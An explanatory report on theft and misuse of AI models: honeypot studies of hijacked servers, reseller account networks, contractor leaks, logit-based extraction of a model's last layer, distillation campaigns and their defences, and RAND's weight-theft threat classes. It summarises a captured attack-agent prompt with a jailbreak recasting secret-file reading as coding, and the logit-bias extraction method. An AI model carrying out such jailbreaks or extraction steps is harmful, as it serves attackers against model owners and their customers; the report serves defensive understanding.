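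The security company Symantec studied who looks for unprotected AI servers by setting up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated one and recorded what visitors sent. By the time Symantec published its report in October 2026, the decoy had logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most visitors were looking for usable models, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*.

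One visitor mistook the decoy for a working model and sent it the full instructions for an automated attack tool. The instructions were to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. They also included a jailbreak that described reading secret files as ordinary programming work. The tool's operators wanted to use someone else's model to plan the attack, at the owner's expense.

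According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the decoy recorded these instructions but did not run the attacker's tools, so the study is not evidence of whether the plan would have worked. Symantec also did not report how many groups sent the requests or how many real victims the tool had, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. The total of 127,000 is a poor guide to either number, since one scanner can send thousands of requests and some scanners belong to researchers and search engines.

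In a smaller experiment, a researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, as a powerful AI server. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed it within three hours, and it received 113,000 requests in a month. Only 23% of the traffic had to do with AI, according to AppSec Adventures' *LLMjacking* (2026), and the people who used the supposed model had it process technical documents and write erotic novels.

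Other decoys support Symantec's finding that some visitors have more harmful aims. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its open decoy servers, two of them to run automated tools for breaking into systems. Owners have little time to secure a server they have exposed by mistake. Pillar Security traced an underground marketplace that tested servers for resale, on average, two to eight hours after public scanning.

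These decoys can't measure how common the other kinds of theft are, because a thief with a working key can go straight to the provider and doesn't need to look for an open server.

### Resellers and "hydra clusters"

Some resellers open accounts themselves instead of stealing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls their networks "hydra clusters". A hydra cluster spreads its customers' requests over many fraudulent accounts, some with Anthropic and others with cloud companies that offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. Its customers included people collecting Claude's answers to train competing models, and it mixed their requests with unrelated traffic.

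A reseller charges its customers and pays the provider as little as possible. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who automate sign-ups and exploit free trials, which leaves the provider to pay for the computing. Anthropic found that the fraudsters most often abused accounts for education, security research and start-ups.

Each account can look like an ordinary customer with normal traffic, so rate limits do little. Regional blocks fail because the account appears to belong to someone in a permitted country. Identity checks at sign-up are meant to stop this, but they fail when false details are easy to produce in bulk.

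Bans are too slow for a network of this size. A provider that closed 100 accounts a day would need 200 days to close 20,000, even if the reseller opened no new ones, and Anthropic reports that a new account replaces each banned one. Some sellers of stolen access promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the first account, according to a Financial Times report relayed in LB.ua's *FT* (2026). For these sellers, a ban costs the price of one more account. According to Google, average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, which could mean that bans are making accounts scarce or that more people want them.

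Customers of these services take a risk too. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a case in which somebody added a researcher's honeypot to a service offering "free" AI models. A programmer's coding assistant connected to the honeypot and sent it the session history and details of the files on the programmer's computer. A criminal running the same server could have read all this and tampered with the answers.

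### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has tried to stop people selling unauthorized access, including a network it calls Storm-2139. It divides the network's members into those who made the tools, those who supplied them and those who used them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members gathered customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including the company's Azure OpenAI Service. It alleges that they then altered what the services could do and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful material such as sexual images of celebrities.

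Microsoft discovered the intrusion in July 2024 and revoked the unauthorized access, according to teiss. In December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

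Microsoft considers the seizure an effective disruption and a powerful deterrent. It cites the group's reaction as evidence. Members speculated about who the defendants were, blamed one another and, in several cases, apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse fellow members. They also published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft gives no figures for misuse before and after the seizure, and it acknowledges that no disruption is complete in one day. The case may have broken up one network, but Google's findings from 2026 suggest the trade as a whole has grown since.

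### Access through contractors

A provider can also lose control of access it gave to a partner. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected testers because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum gained access the same day. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they supported their claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

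Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had learned by breaching Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly used the model regularly afterwards, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

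If Bloomberg's account is right, the group used a contractor's access and never had to apply, so the vetting of testers did not fail. The problem was that the contractor's access covered more than the contractor's work required.

### How well do the defences work?

Most evidence on defences comes from individual incidents and companies' descriptions of their own work. This evidence shows how a defence can help, but rarely how often it does.

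**Short-lived and narrow keys.** Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which makes login software, advises customers to use credentials that expire soon and open only the model they need. In the million-dollar theft, a key that expired after an hour would have cut the loss to about an eighth, provided the thief couldn't get another. But thieves often can get another. According to CrowdStrike's account in Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, an attacker in May 2026 used a long-lasting key to enter a cloud account that initially had no access to AI models, then obtained wider permissions and switched the models on. A narrow key therefore helps most if its holder can't use it to gain wider permissions or create more keys.

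Stronger logins have a similar limit. In April 2026, OpenAI told members of its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity to switch to passkeys (a replacement for passwords stored on a device) or physical security keys. These make it harder to log in as someone else, but after a successful login the user's device holds a token that proves who they are. Google found one group that bypassed passwords and second login steps by tricking people into handing over such tokens. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber offers some protection, because a stolen token should not work from an unlisted address, but it does not stop an intruder already inside the customer's network.

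A rate limit slowed the attacker in CrowdStrike's case, but only after nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports that Google recommends spending caps, along with budget alerts that go to security staff as well as the finance department. A cap that the cloud company enforces is designed to limit the loss, but it may also interrupt the customer's own work. An alert helps only if someone acts on it quickly. Neither measure is much help against a thief who wants a few harmful answers, since these may cost less than the normal daily variation in the customer's spending. Crystal Morin of Sysdig warns that thieves who use little can go unnoticed.

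Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* advises owners to block all outside connections to a server that only one computer uses, and to require proper authentication on any other server. This is the best-supported defence, because the attackers in the honeypot studies were looking for servers without a login. But it depends on every owner to set this up, and safer defaults in the software would reach more owners than advice does.

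**Detection of linked accounts.** Accounts that look harmless one by one may share a payment method, send similar requests or become active at the same moments. Anthropic has built systems to find such patterns. It says it traced three campaigns, one of them still under way at the time, to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This shows that the method can uncover large networks, but Anthropic gives no figures for the share it misses or the rate of false matches. False matches matter because employees of one company may also share a payment method and work on similar tasks.

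**Sharing of indicators.** When a network spreads its accounts over several companies, each company sees only part of its activity. Anthropic now passes technical signs of abuse to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing has helped to identify culprits in some of its investigations, where partners confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It is not publicly known whether sharing has reduced the number of fraudulent accounts.

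**Checks on partners.** A provider can require contractors and cloud partners to follow the same rules as trusted customers, with named users, hardware keys and access only to the models their work requires. The case for this rests on the Mythos incident and common sense, as there is little public evidence of how well such checks work. The checks also have to cover people who don't need the model, since the forum's members reportedly started from access that a contractor held for other work.

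## Can a model be copied by collecting its answers?

Some customers of the reseller networks want Claude's answers so they can train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Model extraction, in the strict sense, means recovering the original model's weights from its responses. Officials and companies often use "extraction" for both. Distillation is routine in industry, but the best-known extraction attack on commercial language models recovered only a single layer.

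### Recovering weights through an API

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each step, it calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model's last layer produces the scores by multiplying a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix of weights, *W*. The number *h*, called the model's hidden dimension or width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. The original LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

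This difference in size makes the attack possible. If a model had a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, each set of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Anyone who plotted enough of them would see the plane and conclude that the width was two. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied the same reasoning in thousands of dimensions. They sent a model many random prompts, stacked the scores in a matrix, and counted its independent directions. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's true width, and then stopped.

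An attacker can also use the same matrix to recover the last layer's weights, *W*, in a scrambled form. A standard factorization, *Q* = *UΣV*ᵀ, gives *UΣ* = *WG*, where *G* is an *h* × *h* matrix. The attacker does not know *G*, and so does not learn how the original model arranges its internal numbers.

Commercial APIs did not return raw scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API reported the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to a token's score to make that token more or less likely. The researchers added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token *R* that was already the likeliest. All five reported values, *y*, contain the same unknown term from the softmax formula, and subtracting one from another removes it:

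score of token *i* − score of *R* = *yᵢ* − *y_R* − *B*

Each request therefore revealed four scores. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so collecting the full set of scores for one prompt would take about 25,000 requests.

OpenAI gave permission for attacks on five of its models and confirmed the widths that the researchers found.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
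|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

These tiny sums buy only a tiny part of the model. In the largest LLaMA model, the last layer would contain about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, and no immediate practical consequence of having the last one. But they did show that an API can leak exact weights through features that look harmless.

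OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. Every available fix limits what customers can do. Removing the logit bias, for instance, would hinder programmers who use it to force answers into a fixed format. A provider can instead stop customers from using the bias and receiving probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not prevent it.

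### How distillation works

Distillation needs no access to the original's weights. In the form that Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, a "student" model learns to reproduce the whole set of probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to the next token, as *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) explains. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

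full loss = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Developers often "soften" the teacher's probabilities first, by dividing its scores by a number above one, so that the student also learns which unlikely tokens the teacher considers nearly right.

A customer of a hosted model normally sees only the token that the teacher chose, *x*. The student can still learn from it with the ordinary objective for training language models, which *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives as the standard method for someone copying a hosted reasoning model:

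text loss = −log *q*(*x*).

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The full loss is 0.89 (using natural logarithms). The text loss is 0.69 if the teacher outputs the first word, 1.20 for the second and 1.61 for the third. These losses also average 0.89 when weighted by how often the teacher outputs each word. Training on text therefore pushes the student in the same direction, on average, as training on the probabilities. Training on text is noisier, so the student needs more examples, which a distiller can buy.

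Text can also be sufficient in practice because a complete, correct solution to a programming problem teaches a method, and the student model gains little from knowing how likely the teacher model was to phrase each line differently. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out that matching probabilities is impossible through today's APIs. The industry now uses "distillation" to mean training on text from a stronger model.

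The most valuable text to collect is often the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. A student model trained only on final answers has to learn the method without examples of it. A teacher model can also help by writing practice problems or grading the student's attempts, rather than by supplying text to imitate.

A student does not learn everything the teacher can do. It has to be a capable model to begin with, and it learns mainly about the subjects the prompts cover. It learns the teacher's refusals only if the training data include them, and it does not get the teacher's safety classifiers. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but the teacher's owner can't require them.

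### The campaigns against Claude and other models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The token counts in the table are based on Lambert's assumption that one exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |
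| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, image analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding and tool use over many steps |

The three companies' exchanges total more than 16 million, or about 670 for each of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not state how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month, 670 exchanges would come to 22 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer with a coding assistant. A cap of 100 requests a day would not affect an account working at that rate. If all 24,000 accounts used their full allowance, they could send 2.4 million requests a day and finish in a week. A cap of 10 a day, which many paying customers would find intolerable, would stretch the work to only 67 days, and the distillers could shorten that by opening more accounts.

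Some accounts were busier than others. Moonshot's traffic came from "hundreds" of accounts, which averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, so a cap might have caught some of them. Comparing accounts revealed more. Anthropic saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. It says it used request metadata to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to match activity to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

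Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, but other American companies reported similar activity that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that it saw signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. According to Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, about what it called industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum described coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US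 AI models* (2026) reports that the memorandum named no companies.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, which helped write a risk framework for open-weight models. The agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 at the latest. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as writing that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

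SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the allegations by company. DeepSeek allegedly used the answers to train its R1 and V3 models. Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. StepFun allegedly spread its requests over a pool of employee accounts. MiniMax allegedly also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

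The models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could therefore have used GPT-5's answers only to train later models or revised versions of earlier ones.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they didn't estimate that cost. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost at most about $56,000, or 1% of the published figure. The agencies allege a much longer campaign against several providers, so the true cost could be far higher, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing the volume of exchanges.

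China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's charges "pure slander" in April. In September, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the government ordered or coordinated them.

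### How much progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic claims that the accused companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The published evidence mostly concerns whether these companies collected answers. It is fairly strong on that point because several providers report the same pattern, but it does not show how much better the resulting models became. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the accused companies can do. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside.

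The companies collected very different amounts of data, so the effects probably differ widely too. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. MiniMax collected an estimated 6 to 16 times as much, and Lambert thinks its data and Moonshot's combined could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek collected less than a fifth as much as Olmo 3's developers used, and Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on its next model. These estimates include only the traffic that Anthropic detected.

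Distillation can also explain only part of a reasoning model's ability because of how developers now train these models. After supervised fine-tuning, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times, a program checks the results, and training reinforces whatever led to success. This stage is meant to improve the model's own behaviour, so the model has to generate the attempts itself, and a teacher model's answers mainly provide the starting point.

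That starting point can save a lot of computing. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets 64 attempts at each problem. It will succeed at least once on only about 6% of the problems, and it learns almost nothing from the rest. If imitation first raises its success rate to one in 20, that share rises to 96%. The developer could reach the same success rate in other ways, such as using easier problems or many more attempts, but more slowly.

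*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues on these grounds that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese developers much. Its best evidence is an experiment in DeepSeek's paper on R1, in which the company trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. The method worked, though it was less efficient and produced a somewhat odd model. The experiment does not rule out that distillation contributed earlier, because the reasoning model started from the base version of V3, and the US agencies allege that distilled answers were used to train V3 as well.

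In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind. Choosing a teacher is also difficult, since developers of fully open models have often found that a smaller model teaches better than the strongest one. He thinks Fable 5 probably appeared too late for its alleged use to have affected Kimi K3.

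All of these parties have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports, which it already supported. Zyphra distils from other companies' models, as the essay acknowledges, and Lambert has used synthetic data to build open models. The critics' arguments are still easier to check, because they rest on published training methods.

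The White House memorandum itself states that models built through covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Distillation can still be the core of the companies' strategy, as the agencies state, even if the resulting models are inferior. According to Uren, DeepSeek's own technical report puts its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models.

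That lag does not prove that a copy must always be worse, because a distiller has to wait for the teacher's release before collecting answers, and Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips. Lambert recalls that a Claude Sonnet model once overtook the larger Opus line, which he attributes largely to good distillation inside Anthropic. On the present evidence, distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, some more than others, but is unlikely to explain most of their progress. A commentator at Interconnected expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback, and worst for independent laboratories that lack a large technology company's data.

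### Defences and their costs

Distillation works with text alone, so a provider can't stop it by withholding the model's probabilities. Withholding them does block the more efficient method of matching the full distribution, and it makes the model's weights harder to extract. But it also prevents programmers from using the probabilities to judge how certain the model is.

Hiding reasoning traces is a stronger measure, since it removes the text from which a student model learns most. OpenAI did not show its models' raw traces by default. Google at first showed Gemini's traces and later hid them, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. Hiding traces makes it harder for users to check how the model reached an answer, and researchers who had built on Gemini's traces lost access to them.

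Distillers have tried to get around this by asking for the reasoning in another form. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the steps the model actually took, but can still be a good explanation to learn from. Software faults can also undermine the measure. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October on a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces between models.

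Detection lets a provider leave answers unchanged for users it does not suspect. Besides its tools for linking accounts, Anthropic has built classifiers to detect requests that try to draw out a model's reasoning. The US agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage at once and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A company that tests models on a large scale, or has just moved its business to a new provider, may show the same patterns. Detection also tends to come late, and banning a distiller does not delete the answers it has already collected.

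**Altering the answers.** Some researchers have tried to make answers useful to a reader but harmful to a student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this while the model is writing. The provider keeps a small "proxy student" and estimates, for each possible next token, how much training on that token would worsen the proxy's performance on a chosen task. It then picks tokens according to an adjusted score:

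adjusted score = log *p*(*v*) + *λd*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the model's normal probability for the token, *d*(*v*) is the estimated damage to the student, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the second would do more damage, so that *λd* is 1 for it and 0 for the first. The second token's probability then rises to about 64%. A token that the model considers absurd stays unlikely, unless *λ* is very large.

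Another approach is to rewrite the trace after the model has finished it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that student models trained on rewritten traces scored close to random guessing (about 10%) on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Replacing only 30 tokens in each trace had a limited effect.

The harm to legitimate users is easy to underestimate, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be clumsy or hard to follow. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* therefore argues that tests have to measure the fluency and usefulness of the reasoning as well as the teacher's accuracy. The defence in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace to keep the whole coherent and the changes hard to notice, since distillers can throw away any trace they recognize as altered.

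Researchers have tested most of these defences only against attackers who follow a fixed procedure. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that similar defences elsewhere in machine learning failed once attackers adapted to them. A distiller might choose its questions more carefully, clean up the answers before training, or use an API feature to write the beginning of the model's reply.

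The copier might also continue training its model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths on a small student model, and found that the defense broke easily once the student went on to reinforcement learning. This matters in practice because the accused companies use reinforcement learning anyway.

The US agencies recommend altering answers only for accounts that a provider suspects of distillation, and doing so secretly, because suspects who were told would move to other accounts. The provider might reduce the depth of the reasoning or give a different correct solution. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal. By contrast, when Fable 5 reroutes a flagged request to a weaker model, the user receives a notice. Secret changes may also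 lead honest customers with heavy workloads to doubt answers that nobody has altered.

**Watermarks that pass to the student.** A text watermark is a statistical preference in a model's choice of words. At each step, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary the model slightly favours. Readers don't notice the preference, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens. A student model trained on enough of this text may acquire the same preference, in which case researchers call the watermark "radioactive".

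The owner needs a lot of text to detect a faint preference. Suppose half of all tokens would be favoured by chance, and a suspected student outputs favoured tokens 51% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, the excess is well within ordinary random variation. In 100,000 tokens, it is more than six standard deviations if the choices are independent, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

In *TextSeal* (2026), researchers distilled a model with 14 billion parameters into a "student" with 3 billion, using watermarked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. They then gave the student the beginning of each training text and recorded which token it ranked as most likely to come next. If the watermark has passed to the student, its predictions lean towards the tokens that the watermark favours. This test is practical for an open-weight student, because anyone can inspect its predictions. *Watermark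 Basins* (2026) covers suspected copies that the owner can only query.

A careful distiller can weaken the mark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) found that the student inherits much less of it when the favoured set depends on a longer run of preceding tokens, because each run then appears less often in the training data. Shorter runs pass on a clearer signal, but an outsider can work out the rule more easily. A distiller who does so can cancel the mark by applying the opposite preference whenever the student generates text.

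A surviving watermark can give an owner evidence for a complaint or a lawsuit. It does not prove who collected the answers, because a developer may have trained on watermarked text that other people posted online. It also does not let the owner switch the student model off.

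## Who could steal model weights, and what has happened so far?

Someone who copies a model's weights has the original model, not the imitation that distillation produces. RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which this happened to one of the most capable models of its time. Both leaks became public because the weights circulated online. A thief who kept the weights private would leave no such trace, so judging the danger also requires estimating who could steal weights, and how.

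### Five classes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* grades attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), which covers the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. The same group can therefore fall into different classes. A capable gang counts as OC2 when it attacks targets at random, but may reach OC3 when it spends months on one company. The last column of the table shows how many of 38 attack methods each class has at least a 60% chance of carrying out, based on RAND's scores.

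| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Methods with at least a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | 0 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker working alone | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but more access | Up to $1 million | 13 |
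| OC4 | Foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | 18 |
| OC5 | Leading cyber power on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | 29 |

The leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations.

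### How they could get in

RAND calls the 38 methods "attack vectors" and divides them into nine categories. Each vector has a score for each class of attacker, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The table gives one example from each category.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Using a known flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
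| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Using flaws in that system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
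| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Tampering with code that the victim builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Amateurs do best with unpatched software, exposed passwords and gullible staff, and a company can do something about all three without exotic technology. The number of promising methods then jumps from two to 13 between OC2 and OC3, where attackers can find previously unknown software flaws, corrupt suppliers and bribe employees. Nine vectors score 1 for everyone below OC4, including an armed break-in and getting an agent hired by the company. (RAND's own text counts eight.)

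Weights can be stolen in so many ways that strong defenses against one category of attack do little against another. For example, a company with excellent software security can still unknowingly hire a spy.

### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the others came from government, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. They gave estimates, commented on RAND's drafts, and then discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave opinions in words or as ranges, so the final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND disregarded claims that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

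The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two higher classes, so the scores are least reliable for states, the attackers that governments worry about most. On AI-specific attacks, most experts agreed only that the uncertainty was large.

The score also gives only the chance of completing one useful step against an average technology company with basic security. A theft usually takes several steps, so a high score doesn't mean that the attacker will probably get the weights. If a theft needs three independent steps and each has a 50% chance, it succeeds about 13% of the time. Attackers can try again, and ten such operations, against one company or several, would have a 74% chance of at least one success if they were independent. But a company that notices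 one attempt will probably strengthen its defences before the next.

### Insiders

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An outsider may need months to obtain the access that a senior researcher already has. Employees can steal for money, out of a grievance, or because someone is threatening them. They can also help a thief unknowingly, by answering a phishing email.

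RAND puts insiders in the same attacker class as criminal syndicates (OC3) because defending against either takes about the same investment, though the measures only partly overlap. Its OC3 score for each attack method describes the most capable attacker in the class. An average disgruntled employee would do much worse at most of these methods, but may not need them to steal the weights.

Weights are in one respect easier to protect from insiders than other secrets. An engineer can remember a model's design and describe it to a new employer, but nobody can memorize 405 billion numbers, so a thief has to move a very large file. Most employees who work with a model also don't need to read its weights directly. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to RAND's analysis, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) looked at the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which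 can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted considered human routes to this knowledge highly feasible for attackers of every class, including amateurs.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

A thief who can run the weights bypasses every control that an API provides, and can fine-tune the model to remove its trained refusals or use it as the starting point for a new model. The thief can also distill the model, which means training another model on its outputs. Having the weights makes this easier because they give access to the model's full probabilities, which hosted services withhold, and the only limit is the available computing power.

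The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent for generating 1,000 tokens with it. At half a cent, $78 million would buy about 15.6 trillion tokens. These figures are for a 2023 model, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it explains why weights are an attractive target.

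To run a stolen model, a thief still needs expensive processors and people who can operate them. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, but this is a weak barrier. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture, and RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights.

A thief gets only the stolen version of the model and may not know how to make the next one, while the owner can keep improving its copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that learned none of the new techniques for two years would need eight times as much computing power as one that kept up. The thief can learn some of these techniques from the weights, but not all.

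How long stolen weights stay useful depends on the thief's purpose. A company that wants to compete with the owner also needs later versions of the model. Its stolen copy may be worth little once open-weight models catch up, which tends to take several months. A criminal who wants help with an attack can use the old version for as long as it is good enough for that.

### Leaks and thefts on the public record

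**LLaMA, 2023.** The weights got out while Meta was sharing them with approved researchers, so the leak did not require a break-in at Meta.

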